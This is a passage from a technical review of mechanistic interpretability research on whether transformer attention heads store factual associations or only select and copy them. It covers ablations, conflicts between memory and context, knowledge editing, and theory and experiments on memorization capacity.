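The damage was specific to capitals. Removing the 75 heads from Pythia 12B barely changed accuracy on two other relations (0.89 before and 0.90 after). The scores also predicted what heads do in a running model. Elhelo and Geva ran prompts like "This is a document about England" and checked which heads promoted "London". The results correlated with the weight-based scores at 0.85 in Llama-3.1 8B and 0.88 in GPT-2 XL.

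To check the test, they ran it on random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's real OV matrices. In five models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

Random matrices don't rule out every trivial explanation, though. The embeddings of related words tend to be similar, so a head that merely copies "France" may also promote "French" and "Paris", and with $k=10$ that could count as storing the capital. A random matrix scrambles these similarities, so it can't produce the effect. A better control would be to replace the OV matrix with the identity matrix, which copies its input, and count how many capitals reach the top 10.

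In every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva also passed the embeddings through the first MLP before applying the OV matrix, unless the head was in the first layer and so came before that MLP. This brings the vectors closer to what later heads actually receive, but the MLP, rather than the head, could have added the capital. Llama-3.1 70B is therefore the clearest test of the heads alone, because they used only the embeddings there. The best head still found the capital for 87% of the pairs.

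Results are weaker for other kinds of fact, especially in the newer models. For products and their makers, such as (Xbox, Microsoft), the best head scored 0.65 in GPT-2 XL, 0.36 in Llama-3.1 70B and 0.18 in Llama-3.1 8B. Removing the top heads cut GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.08, but Llama-3.1 70B's fell only from 0.67 to 0.64 and Llama-3.1 8B's from 0.54 to 0.51. For official languages, removing the top heads lowered Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90. The evidence that heads contain facts is therefore strong for capitals but much weaker for facts in general.

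These results also don't explain the early attention effect in Qwen. Elhelo and Geva did not test a Qwen model, and most of the heads they identified were in middle and upper layers, whereas the tracing effect in Qwen appears in roughly the first five layers. Their test covers early layers poorly, so it can't rule out that early heads store facts.

### Heads that produce the answer during recall

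In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) first looked for the moment when a running model retrieves an answer, then checked the weights of the heads involved. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly.

They first blocked the last token from attending to the subject, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. The last token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject's information later.

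Next they projected each attention block's output at the last token onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event if the top token was the model's eventual answer. At least one attention block produced one for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for MLP blocks. By this measure, attention usually delivers the answer to the end of the prompt.

Finally, they applied the OV-matrix test to the extraction events, using the embeddings of the subject's tokens without passing them through an MLP first. In 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its top 10 outputs for at least one of the subject's tokens. These mappings involved 150 of GPT-2 XL's heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

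Geva and colleagues do not compare these figures with a random baseline, but we can make a rough estimate. With a four-token subject and a layer of 25 heads, the test has 1,000 places where the answer could appear. If those places were filled uniformly at random from about 50,000 tokens, the answer would appear about 2% of the time. Common words would appear more often, though probably not 30% of the time.

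It is less clear what these mappings contain. For the subject "iPod Classic", one head maps "iPod" to "Apple", which is the fact in question. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, another head maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". "Dutch" is correct, but the head has only learned that "van" often occurs in Dutch names and has no information about van Limborch. A third head links "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish", and "Yuan" to "Chinese" and "Beijing". Associations like these can complete a prompt correctly without any stored fact about the subject.

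Some heads also map words in both directions. The head that maps "Finland" to "Finnish" also maps "Finnish" to "Finland", and it links "Chicago" and "Illinois" both ways. It looks more like a head that promotes related words than one that looks up an object for a given subject.

### Holding an answer or selecting it

The results so far fit both kinds of head in the invented example. A head may hold the association, as head A does, or only select an answer that an earlier MLP has written into the subject's vector, as head B does.

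A mapping found from raw embeddings supports the view that the head stores the fact. No MLP has added anything to these embeddings, so the link must lie in the OV matrix or in the embeddings themselves. The same output from an enriched vector, taken from the running model after several MLPs have added to it, would be consistent with the head either storing the fact or passing on what the MLPs added.

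Geva and colleagues found that most of this enrichment comes from MLPs. They measured it with a Wikipedia word count much like the one Choe and colleagues later used. At the last subject token, the share of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP blocks at that token reduced this share by about 88%, whereas zeroing attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

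They also tested whether the heads need the enriched vector by replacing the subject's vectors during recall with versions from earlier layers, going back as far as the embeddings. The share of prompts with an extraction event fell by up to 50%. If that is a relative drop, the share fell from 68.2% to about 34%, only slightly above the 30.2% that remained when they blocked all attention to the subject. For typical CounterFact subjects, the heads therefore seem to get very little from an unenriched vector. The swap may exaggerate this, since heads in upper layers never normally receive raw embeddings.

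Geva and colleagues found that, at extraction events, the answer ranked first in the attention output but only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's own vector. They correctly conclude that the heads don't just pass the answer on unchanged. But a head can raise an answer from 1,000th to first without storing the fact, even though the result seems to suggest that it does store it. For example, a vector for France may favour "French", "wine" and hundreds of other words over "Paris", and a head that passes on only capital cities would still output "Paris".

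Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found heads that behave much like this. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, and split each head's contribution to the answer by the tokens it attended to. They called a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject was at least ten times its contribution from the relation. One subject head outputs "basketball" for basketball players and no other sport. It does so even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the sport is irrelevant. Other subject heads extract countries.

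Chughtai and colleagues used these heads' OV matrices as probes on enriched subject vectors. A sport head gave sensible answers for athletes and no sport for Stephen Hawking. The simplest explanation is that MLPs had already added each athlete's sport to the athlete's vector, since a head that only outputs "basketball" has no room to store a list of players. Chughtai and colleagues agree, describing the early MLPs as looking up the facts that the heads then extract.

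Chughtai and colleagues also found relation heads, which attend to words like "country" and promote many countries at once, whatever the subject is. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", such a head raises both "Italy" and "Spain", so looking only at the right answer could mislead. When the researchers patched the strongest relation heads with activations from other prompts, performance did not fall on average, so these heads contributed nothing specific to the subject. The model arrives at "Italy" by adding up contributions from subject heads, relation heads, heads that attend to both the subject and the relation, and MLPs. The researchers studied mainly one model and a small set of very common attributes, and they call the boundaries between their head types somewhat arbitrary.

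Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, concluded that both attention and MLP layers store knowledge. They split each attention head into neurons. Each neuron pairs a row of $W_V$, which reads from the residual stream, with a column of $W_O$, which writes to it. They scored every neuron in GPT-2 large and Llama-7B by how much adding its output to the residual stream raised the log probability of the right answer. The highest-scoring neurons were all in deep layers. In Llama-7B, attention contributed more than the MLPs when the answer was a country (6.9 against 3.6) and less when it was a number (2.4 against 6.5).

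Knockout experiments support this. Zeroing the top 1% of heads for one type of knowledge, such as capitals, lowered the probability of the right answer by 53.3% in GPT-2 large and 48.2% in Llama-7B. The drop was under 10% for unrelated types of knowledge. This is good evidence that particular heads specialize in particular types of answer, but zeroing a head that only selects capitals would have the same effect as zeroing one that stores them.

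Another experiment by Yu and Ananiadou points towards selection. They traced which earlier components activate the important attention neurons, and found mainly shallow and middle MLP neurons. Zeroing 1,000 of the shallow ones lowered the probability of the answer by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. The large effect is partly due to their having chosen these neurons separately for each sentence. Still, the result shows that the attention neurons depend heavily on MLP outputs. When they projected one important attention neuron in Llama-7B onto the vocabulary, it favoured "German", "Greek", "Dutch" and "Norwegian" together, so something else must single out one of these for a given prompt.

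Research on knowledge circuits does not settle the question either. A circuit is a small subset of a model's heads, MLPs and the connections between them that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on a task. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) builds circuits in GPT-2 Medium from facts the model gets right, then compares each circuit alone with the full model on other facts. It interprets each component by projecting its output onto the vocabulary. Since these outputs come from a running model, a head whose output projects to "Paris" may have produced the word itself or received it from an earlier component. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), which uses knowledge circuits to study a cause of hallucination, adopts the same view that components together reveal a fact.

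A head might also do neither job. In GPT-2 small, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies two heads that attend to the country and move its name, not its capital, to the end of the prompt. Much of the conversion can then happen there, though the paper also finds signs that part of it takes place inside a head. (Some heads instead promote a capital that the prompt itself supplies, as *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) found.)

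Heads probably store some associations for frequent subjects that have their own token, such as countries. For other subjects, they mostly select information already in the subject's vector. The Space Needle is in the second group because none of its three tokens identifies the building on its own. Any vector that does identify it has already passed through several layers, including their MLPs, so the heads can't be tested on a vector without MLP contributions. Elhelo and Geva tested countries and other subjects with several tokens, and a head's score predicted its output about as well as it did for single-token subjects. But they used vectors from the running model, so the result shows that the heads do the same job for longer names, not that they store the facts.

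For such subjects, a researcher could modify the test by taking the enriched vector at "le", removing its component along the direction for "Seattle", and passing the rest through the head. If "Seattle" still came out, the head would be doing more than selecting a word that was already there. But it might only be translating, because an MLP could have written "Seattle" in a form that the vocabulary projection doesn't recognize.

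### A relation is not a list of facts

Even a head that does hold country–capital links may not store them as separate facts. The best head in Pythia 12B gets 97% of the pairs right, and removing the top heads destroys the whole relation at once. The seven heads that Geva and colleagues saw extracting answers most often in GPT-2 XL contain hundreds of associations each. Yet a head in that model passes everything it reads through just 64 numbers, which means that it can hold at most 64 fully independent pairs exactly. Hundreds of associations can only fit if they share structure or if the head is often imprecise. (How much attention layers can store in total is a separate question.)

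Suppose that training has arranged the embeddings so that one linear transformation maps every country close to its capital. The head then needs only that transformation, and the positions of the two words in the embedding space link France to Paris in particular. It would be odd to say that the head stores this fact, since it would apply the same transformation to a new country. At the other extreme, the OV matrix could contain a separate entry for each country, like the lookup table in Kohonen's and Anderson's models. Fitting a linear map to half of the countries and testing it on the other half could distinguish these cases. If the map worked well on the second half, the relation would have a shared structure that the head could exploit without memorizing each pair.

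If the matrix stored a separate entry for each country, an editor could replace Paris as France's capital without affecting Egypt's. With a shared transformation, the editor would have to add an exception for France, which would tend to affect other countries too because the vectors for countries overlap.

Editing one head may also have little effect, because many heads implement the same relation to different degrees. Pythia 12B has 31 heads above the threshold for capitals, so if one were changed, the other 30 would still promote Paris. In the Llama 3.1 models, which use grouped-query attention, neighbouring heads often implement the same relation, probably because they share a value matrix. In GPT-2 XL, 19 heads lower the score of the correct capital when they attend to the country, so weakening one of them could strengthen the old answer.

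## Telling recalled facts from facts copied out of the prompt

The tests so far mostly used prompts that leave the answer out. Researchers can also put a false answer into the prompt and see whether the model repeats it or gives the one it learned in training. At least for that prompt, an attention head probably helps with copying if removing it makes the false answer less likely and the learned one more likely, and with recall if removing it has the opposite effect.

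### The conflict test

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick gave models a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" counted as the memorized answer and "London" as the in-context answer. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b gave the in-context answer 26% of the time and the memorized one 43% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it repeated the country's name.

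The memorized answer was more common in larger models and for countries that appear often in the training data. Models were also less likely to repeat the false city from the prompt when its name was frequent, like Beijing, than when it was rare, like Palikir.

Wording also has a large effect. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts based on CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the false answer 96% of the time. But when *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) turned the second sentence into a question, the false word's score fell markedly. So some of the 96% probably comes from the model finishing a repeated sentence the same way.

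The test only works if the model has a fact to recall. Ortu and colleagues say they kept only prompts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B met this condition on 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 small did on only 5,179. They filtered the prompts again and still reproduced the main results in both models.

A model can also copy the right answer from the prompt. In "Apple A5 is developed by Google", the subject's name contains the true answer, so a model that answers "Apple" may be copying. Dotsinski and colleagues found that prompts like this skewed the results in some subject areas.

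Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, produced the same problem deliberately by giving GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about a country's capital. The model chose the true one 97.6% of the time. By blocking its attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that it was copying the capital from the true statement and no longer extracting it from the country's name.

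### Measuring and scaling one head

To find out which answer a head favours, researchers project its output at the last token onto the two candidate words. If $z_h$ is the weighted sum of value vectors that head $h$ collects, and $W_O^h$ is the head's slice of the output projection, then

$$\Delta_h = (u_{Warsaw} - u_{London})^\top\, W_O^h\, z_h$$

where $u$ is a word's unembedding. If a head adds 1.2 to the score for "Warsaw" and 0.3 to the score for "London", $\Delta_h$ is 0.9 and the head favours the memorized answer. Multiplying its value vectors by a factor $\alpha$ changes this contribution to $0.9\alpha$. A factor of 0 removes the head, and a negative factor makes it push against the answer it normally favours.

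$\Delta_h$ leaves out the head's effects on later layers, so researchers check it by scaling the head and counting the model's answers.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick measured all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts, half where the model had given the memorized answer and half where it had given the answer in the prompt. They called heads that favoured the memorized answer memory heads and heads that favoured the prompt's answer in-context heads (later papers say context heads). They then picked the head of each kind whose scaling had the strongest effect. Scaling the memory head, in layer 15, by a negative factor raised the share of in-context answers on the full dataset from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. Increasing memorized answers was much harder, since amplifying the same head only raised them to 50%.

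Much of the 86.2% may come from a change in phrasing. Before the intervention, 7,961 of the model's answers began with "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the false city. Once the model starts repeating the sentence from the prompt, the city is an easy word to copy. So the head may affect how the model words its answer as well as which city it favours.

The head also does not control recall in general. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick decomposed its OV matrix and found that its output directions mostly promoted geographical words, such as "Italy" and "Naples" together. On CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, the same scaling made both the recalled and the copied answers less common and invalid answers more common.

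### Memory heads that contain no memory

In GPT-2 small, Ortu and colleagues found that two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of the support for the true answer from heads that favoured it. These two heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score, rather than attending to "iPhone" and promoting "Apple" as one would expect. Lowering the score of "Google" doesn't require any information about who developed the iPhone.

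When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two GPT-2 small heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. Removing both heads lowered it from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia 6.9B, multiplying three heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share from 30% to 50%. These count as memory heads by the usual measure, but they suppress copying, so the conflict test can't show that a head stores a fact. A head can also favour "Warsaw" because it selects an answer that an MLP has already written, as many of the heads in the previous section seem to do.

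The pattern is weaker in a newer model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly promoted the false word, while support for the true one was spread over many heads. They also found that the intervention on GPT-2 small didn't work in subject areas that are rare in the dataset. More than half of the dataset's prompts are about vehicles or computers.

### Removing heads in groups

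Jin and colleagues looked for larger groups of heads. They used path patching, which isolates one head's effect:

1. Run the prompt with the false capital and record every head's output.
2. Run it again with a placeholder instead of the false capital.
3. Repeat the first run with one head set to its output from the second, and all the other heads frozen.

If the false capital becomes less likely relative to the true one in the third run, the head was helping to copy the false capital. To find memory heads, they replaced the country's name with the placeholder.

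They then removed the heads that worked against the answer they wanted, usually about 5% of all heads. On average across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of in-context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

Jin and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capital cities, but removing them also increased memorized answers about related facts. In LLaMA2-7B, the share of memorized answers about official languages rose from 18.8% to 73.7%. In GPT-2 XL, the share rose less, from 37.2% to 50.9%, when the model had to name the country a city is in. They conclude that the heads are universal memory and context heads, and suggest that the two kinds may be mutually exclusive when sources conflict.

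### Fixed groups or changing roles?

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested that conclusion with more kinds of prompt. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, and others contained paragraphs of coherent, persuasive false evidence, often written by another language model. They ranked the heads of a Gemma model by how much removing each one raised the probability of the in-context answer on the single-sentence prompts. They then removed the same heads on the paragraph prompts.

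| Head removed (layer, head) | In-context answer, false sentence | In-context answer, false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads reversed their effect. With a single sentence, removing head 3 in layer 9 helped the false answer, and with a paragraph it helped the true one. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads" because removing them promotes the context. In Jin and colleagues' terms they would be memory heads, at least for the single sentence.)

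This is good evidence against fixed groups, but it doesn't prove that the heads themselves behave differently. Removing a head also changes the input to later layers, which may respond differently to a paragraph than to a sentence even if the head writes much the same vector in both cases. Comparing the head's direct contribution, $\Delta_h$, on the two kinds of prompt could separate these explanations.

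Interactions between heads also make interventions hard to combine. When the prompt contained a false paragraph, the original model assigned the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most helpful component raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, even though each removal helped when made alone. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) takes these results to mean that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

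Li and colleagues also repeated Jin and colleagues' pruning and measured accuracy on prompts without any false statement. If context heads only copied, removing them should have done little harm on these prompts. But Gemma's average accuracy over six kinds of fact fell from 78.1% to 61.2%, and its accuracy on book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3%, so at least some of the removed heads also contributed to recall. Pruning did little harm in LLaMA2-7B, where accuracy fell from 82.5% to 80.6%, and none in LLaMA3-8B, where it rose slightly.

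A small theoretical model shows how one head could do both jobs. Li and colleagues constructed a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs. It has two tasks. In one it recalls the answer $G(s)$ for a subject $s$, and in the other it repeats the token that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The second layer's OV matrix is a lookup table for both:

$$W_{OV} = C_3\sum_{k} u_k\, e_k^\top \;+\; C_4\sum_{s} u_{G(s)}\, e_s^\top$$

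The first sum maps each ordinary token $k$ to itself, which is copying. The second maps each subject to its answer, which is recall. Because the embeddings are nearly at right angles, the two sums barely interfere unless a prompt contains both a subject and a token to copy. In that case, whether the head copies or recalls depends on the strengths $C_3$ and $C_4$ and on how strongly the head attends to each token. Li and colleagues also show that gradient descent can produce such a head in a simplified version of the model.

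The model shows that copying and recall can share a matrix. It provides little evidence about whether real attention heads store facts, because it has no MLPs that could store them instead.

Two of the four heads in the table kept the direction of their effect, and Li and colleagues built a steering method, JuICE, on heads like these. It picks about five heads whose scaling helps the desired answer on every kind of prompt, saves their outputs in a first run and adds scaled copies of them in a second. In Gemma, this raised accuracy with false paragraphs from 0.2% to 73.4%, while accuracy without a conflict stayed about the same (78.1% before and 79.1% after). "Memory head" and "context head" are therefore best read as descriptions of what a head does on a given kind of prompt, since only some heads keep the same role across all the prompts researchers have tried.

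### A predicted cost of editing attention

All of these experiments change heads while the model is running, and none writes a new fact into attention weights, so any conclusion about editing is a prediction.

Suppose an editor changes a head's output weights so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, and a user later supplies a document that places it in London. If the model also uses that head to copy from documents, the edit may make the head write "Paris" instead of "London", and the model may answer "Paris" despite the document. The opposite could happen if the edit weakened a head that suppresses copying, like the two that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The model would then repeat false claims from documents more often, including claims about subjects the edit did not target.

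The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who gave models real questions along with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They removed 3% of heads, chosen because they worked against using the context in the prompts about capitals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL and from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J. Heads found with these artificial prompts therefore also affect how models use ordinary documents. Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions and that they did not measure how removing them affects the model's other abilities.

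An edit's location affects how likely it is to disturb copying. According to *DySCO* (2026), the heads that copy tokens from a long prompt usually make up less than 5% of all heads, so an edit to one arbitrary head would probably miss them. Editing a layer's whole $W_O$ is riskier because every head in the layer writes through that matrix. Most of the heads found with the conflict test are in middle and late layers, so an edit to the first five layers, where the attention effect appears in Qwen, might leave their weights unchanged, though it would still change the vectors they read.

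An MLP-only edit could also make a model ignore documents by making the new fact very strong. The damage could be attributed to editing attention only if it were greater than after an MLP-only edit with the same edit success. The comparison also needs scores from the unedited model, because context affects recall even without an edit. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which six models, when given context, disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the context was relevant.

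## Where facts settle when a model is trained

Some attention heads in pretrained models link countries to their capitals, but it is much harder to tell whether heads hold less common facts. Small models trained on invented facts make this easier to test, because researchers know every fact, can count how many the model learns, and can freeze or remove one kind of block. Most of these experiments measure what attention can store when MLPs are unavailable to store facts. In an ordinary model, most facts may end up in the MLPs.

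### How much one matrix can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, begin with a single matrix that maps each of $N$ inputs to its own answer. It is a lookup table of the kind that Kohonen and Anderson described:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

Here $e_x$ is the vector for input $x$, and $u_{f(x)}$ is the vector for its answer. All the vectors have length one and point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. The matrix only needs to give the right answer the highest score, so its output doesn't have to match the answer's vector exactly.

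Suppose that the input is "France" and the answer is "Paris".

1. The pair (France, Paris) adds 1 to the score for "Paris", because a unit vector's dot product with itself is 1.
2. Nearly every other pair adds a small error, which is the product of two dot products between unrelated vectors. Each dot product is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the error is about $1/d$.
3. The errors have random signs and partly cancel, so $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$.
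4. "Paris" therefore wins as long as $\sqrt{N}/d$ is well below 1, which means that $N$ must be well below $d^2$.

With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 pairs, the typical error is 0.1. The largest error among 10,000 wrong answers is about 0.4, so "Paris" still scores highest. With 100,000 pairs, the largest error rises to about 1.5 and recall begins to fail. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, so its capacity grows in proportion to its parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor.

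A single head in GPT-2 XL is limited to 64 independent pairs only if recall must be exact. If the right answer only has to score highest, the limit grows with the head's width (64) times the width of the residual stream (1,600). That gives 102,400 pairs before the logarithmic reduction and perhaps a few thousand after it, so one head could store hundreds of associations without any shared structure.

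The result requires every input to have a different answer, which is true of countries and their capitals but not of landmarks and their cities. If $K$ landmarks are in Seattle, each adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to Seattle's score when the input is a landmark elsewhere. These errors add up to about $\sqrt{K/d}$, so $K$ can't be much larger than $d$. Nichani and colleagues note that a linear table's capacity may then be as low as $d$.

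### The same facts in attention or in an MLP

A fact depends on a relation as well as a subject, so Nichani and colleagues designed a task with both. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token among random filler, and the model must give the answer at the end. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts to learn, and no two relations share an answer.

They prove that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP can solve this task. The queries and keys make each head attend only to its own share of the subject and relation tokens. The head's OV matrix then maps each token to the sum of all the answers that go with it. For three countries and two relations, the scores look like this:

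| Token | Paris | Cairo | Tokyo | French | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model predicts "Paris" because both tokens support it. This mechanism closely resembles the subject and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, but here the value and output matrices supply all the information, with no contribution from early MLPs.

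In a second construction, the attention layer only copies the vectors for "France" and "capital" to the last position. An MLP then maps their sum to "Paris", storing a separate association for every fact.

Up to logarithmic factors, the attention-only version needs heads with a combined width of at least $S+R$. Its residual stream must also be at least as wide as the number of relations and the number of different answers per relation. The MLP version needs the same combined head width to find the right tokens, but its stream can be much narrower, as long as the stream's width times the MLP's hidden width is at least $SR$. In both versions, the number of facts grows almost linearly with the number of parameters. Nichani and colleagues also show, by counting bits, that no model can do much better.

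They then trained models of many shapes and found the largest set of facts that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The size of this set grew linearly with the total number of parameters. On a set of 1,024 facts, extra attention parameters could make up for a smaller MLP and vice versa, as long as the model had enough attention parameters to pick out the subject and relation.

*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) is even more favourable to attention. It compares an attention-only model with an MLP-based one that has the same number of parameters, and finds that accuracy scales linearly with size in the first but not the second. However, the MLP-based model had just one attention head, which may have limited the information that reached its MLP. In any case, theory gives no reason to think that attention weights can't store facts.

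### Training with MLPs removed or frozen

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on text more like ordinary language. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. They used each model's errors to calculate how many bits it had stored per parameter.

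When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, standard models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Models with MLPs a quarter of the usual size or no MLPs stored about the same amount per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that attention layers can also store knowledge, contrary to conventional belief.

But the figure is per parameter. Removing the MLPs from a GPT-2 layer discards two-thirds of its weights, so the layer stores only about a third as much in total. The result shows that an attention weight can hold as much as an MLP weight when a model has no MLPs, but not how a model with both divides facts between them.

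Attention also seems to learn facts more slowly. When each fact appeared only 100 times, standard models stored about 1 bit per parameter, and removing the MLPs reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5. Shrinking the MLPs to a quarter of their size still made almost no difference, so even small MLPs help with rarer facts.

In the same experiments, the gated MLPs used in LLaMA and Mistral lowered capacity by a factor of about 1.3. Qwen2.5 and LLaMA both have gated MLPs, so gating can't explain why tracing finds a stronger early attention effect in Qwen, even if slower MLPs leave more facts to attention.

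Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze parts of a small Llama-style model at their random starting values and trained the rest. One task was to memorize 262,144 random pairs. In another, the model had to retrieve one of up to 30 pairs listed in the prompt.

| Version | Random pairs memorized | Bits per trainable parameter | Accuracy at retrieving from the prompt |
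|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trained | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Queries and keys frozen | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| Attention pattern random and fixed | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |
| MLPs frozen | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |

(The paper's running text swaps the 2.25 and the 1.13, but the accuracies and parameter counts confirm the values given here.)

In the last two rows, the model with frozen queries and keys, which can't learn where to attend, still memorizes most of the pairs but mostly fails at retrieval, while the model with frozen MLPs mostly succeeds at retrieval but fails to memorize most of the pairs. However, freezing the queries and keys removes only 8% of the trainable parameters and still cuts memorization from 100% to 69%. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorizing, in collaboration with attention.

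None of these versions freezes the value matrices, where attention would store an association. The loss from freezing queries and keys therefore comes from poorer routing, and the experiment doesn't isolate how much the value matrices store.

The result for frozen MLPs also conflicts with Allen-Zhu and Li's longer experiment, in which models without MLPs stored as much per parameter as models with them. Unlike a missing MLP, a frozen one still adds the output of a random function to the residual stream, which may interfere with what attention learns. Training time could matter too, because models with MLPs also did better in Allen-Zhu and Li's shorter experiment.

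### Why MLPs may learn an association first

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) propose a reason for the difference in speed. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a target that changed from sequence to sequence, and half the time by the same generic token. The model had to look back through the sequence to predict the target, but it could predict the generic token just by learning a fixed association with the trigger.

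The second MLP learned the fixed association within the first few training steps, and attention later learned to find the target. When Chen and colleagues removed that MLP after training, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98.

They explain the order by analysing the first training step of a simpler model. The MLP receives the trigger's vector directly, so its update points clearly towards the generic token. Attention has not yet learned which tokens to attend to, so it averages over the whole sequence. Its signal is about $N$ times smaller, where $N$ is the vocabulary size, and attention needs on the order of $N$ examples to learn the association reliably. When they trained a model without MLPs, the value matrix eventually learned both kinds of association.

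Chen and colleagues count factual recall as reasoning, because the model has to combine the subject with the relation, so this isn't evidence that MLPs store facts while attention reasons. In one example, Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079 as the next word after "Madrid is located in". Replacing some MLP weights with a low-rank approximation lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. The discarded part of the weights must have favoured the generic word. The link between Madrid and Spain survived, but it could be in the rest of the MLP weights or in attention.

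The argument about speed could still apply to facts. Once earlier layers have combined the tokens of "Space Needle" at the last one, "le", an MLP at that position receives the whole name in one vector. A later head at "of" must first learn to attend to "le" before its value matrix gets a clear signal. This would favour the MLP, although Chen and colleagues' proof covers only a much simpler model.

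### Adding facts with small adapters

Researchers can also ask which weights learn new facts most easily in a model that already has both kinds of block. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $a$ is a fixed scale, and the rank $r$ sets how many parameters the adapter has. A researcher can compare attention and MLP adapters of equal size by choosing different ranks for the two kinds of matrices.

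Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained LoRA adapters to memorize random token sequences. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. The next table gives the bits stored per parameter with adapters of about 37,000 parameters on a model of 2.2 million parameters.

| Training steps | MLP only | Attention and MLP | Attention only | MLP relative to attention |
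|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 2.61 | 2.42 | 1.35 | 1.93 times |
| 64K | 2.89 | 2.76 | 1.75 | 1.65 times |
| 256K | 3.06 | 2.99 | 2.03 | 1.51 times |

The MLP adapter stores the most, and splitting the same number of parameters between MLP and attention blocks doesn't increase storage. The gap between the MLP and attention adapters narrows with training, which again suggests that attention learns more slowly. The gap was much larger in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the MLP adapter stored 2.27 bits and the attention adapter 0.53, but Tan and colleagues trained those adapters for only 16K steps. The attention adapter was also sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing when they tripled it.

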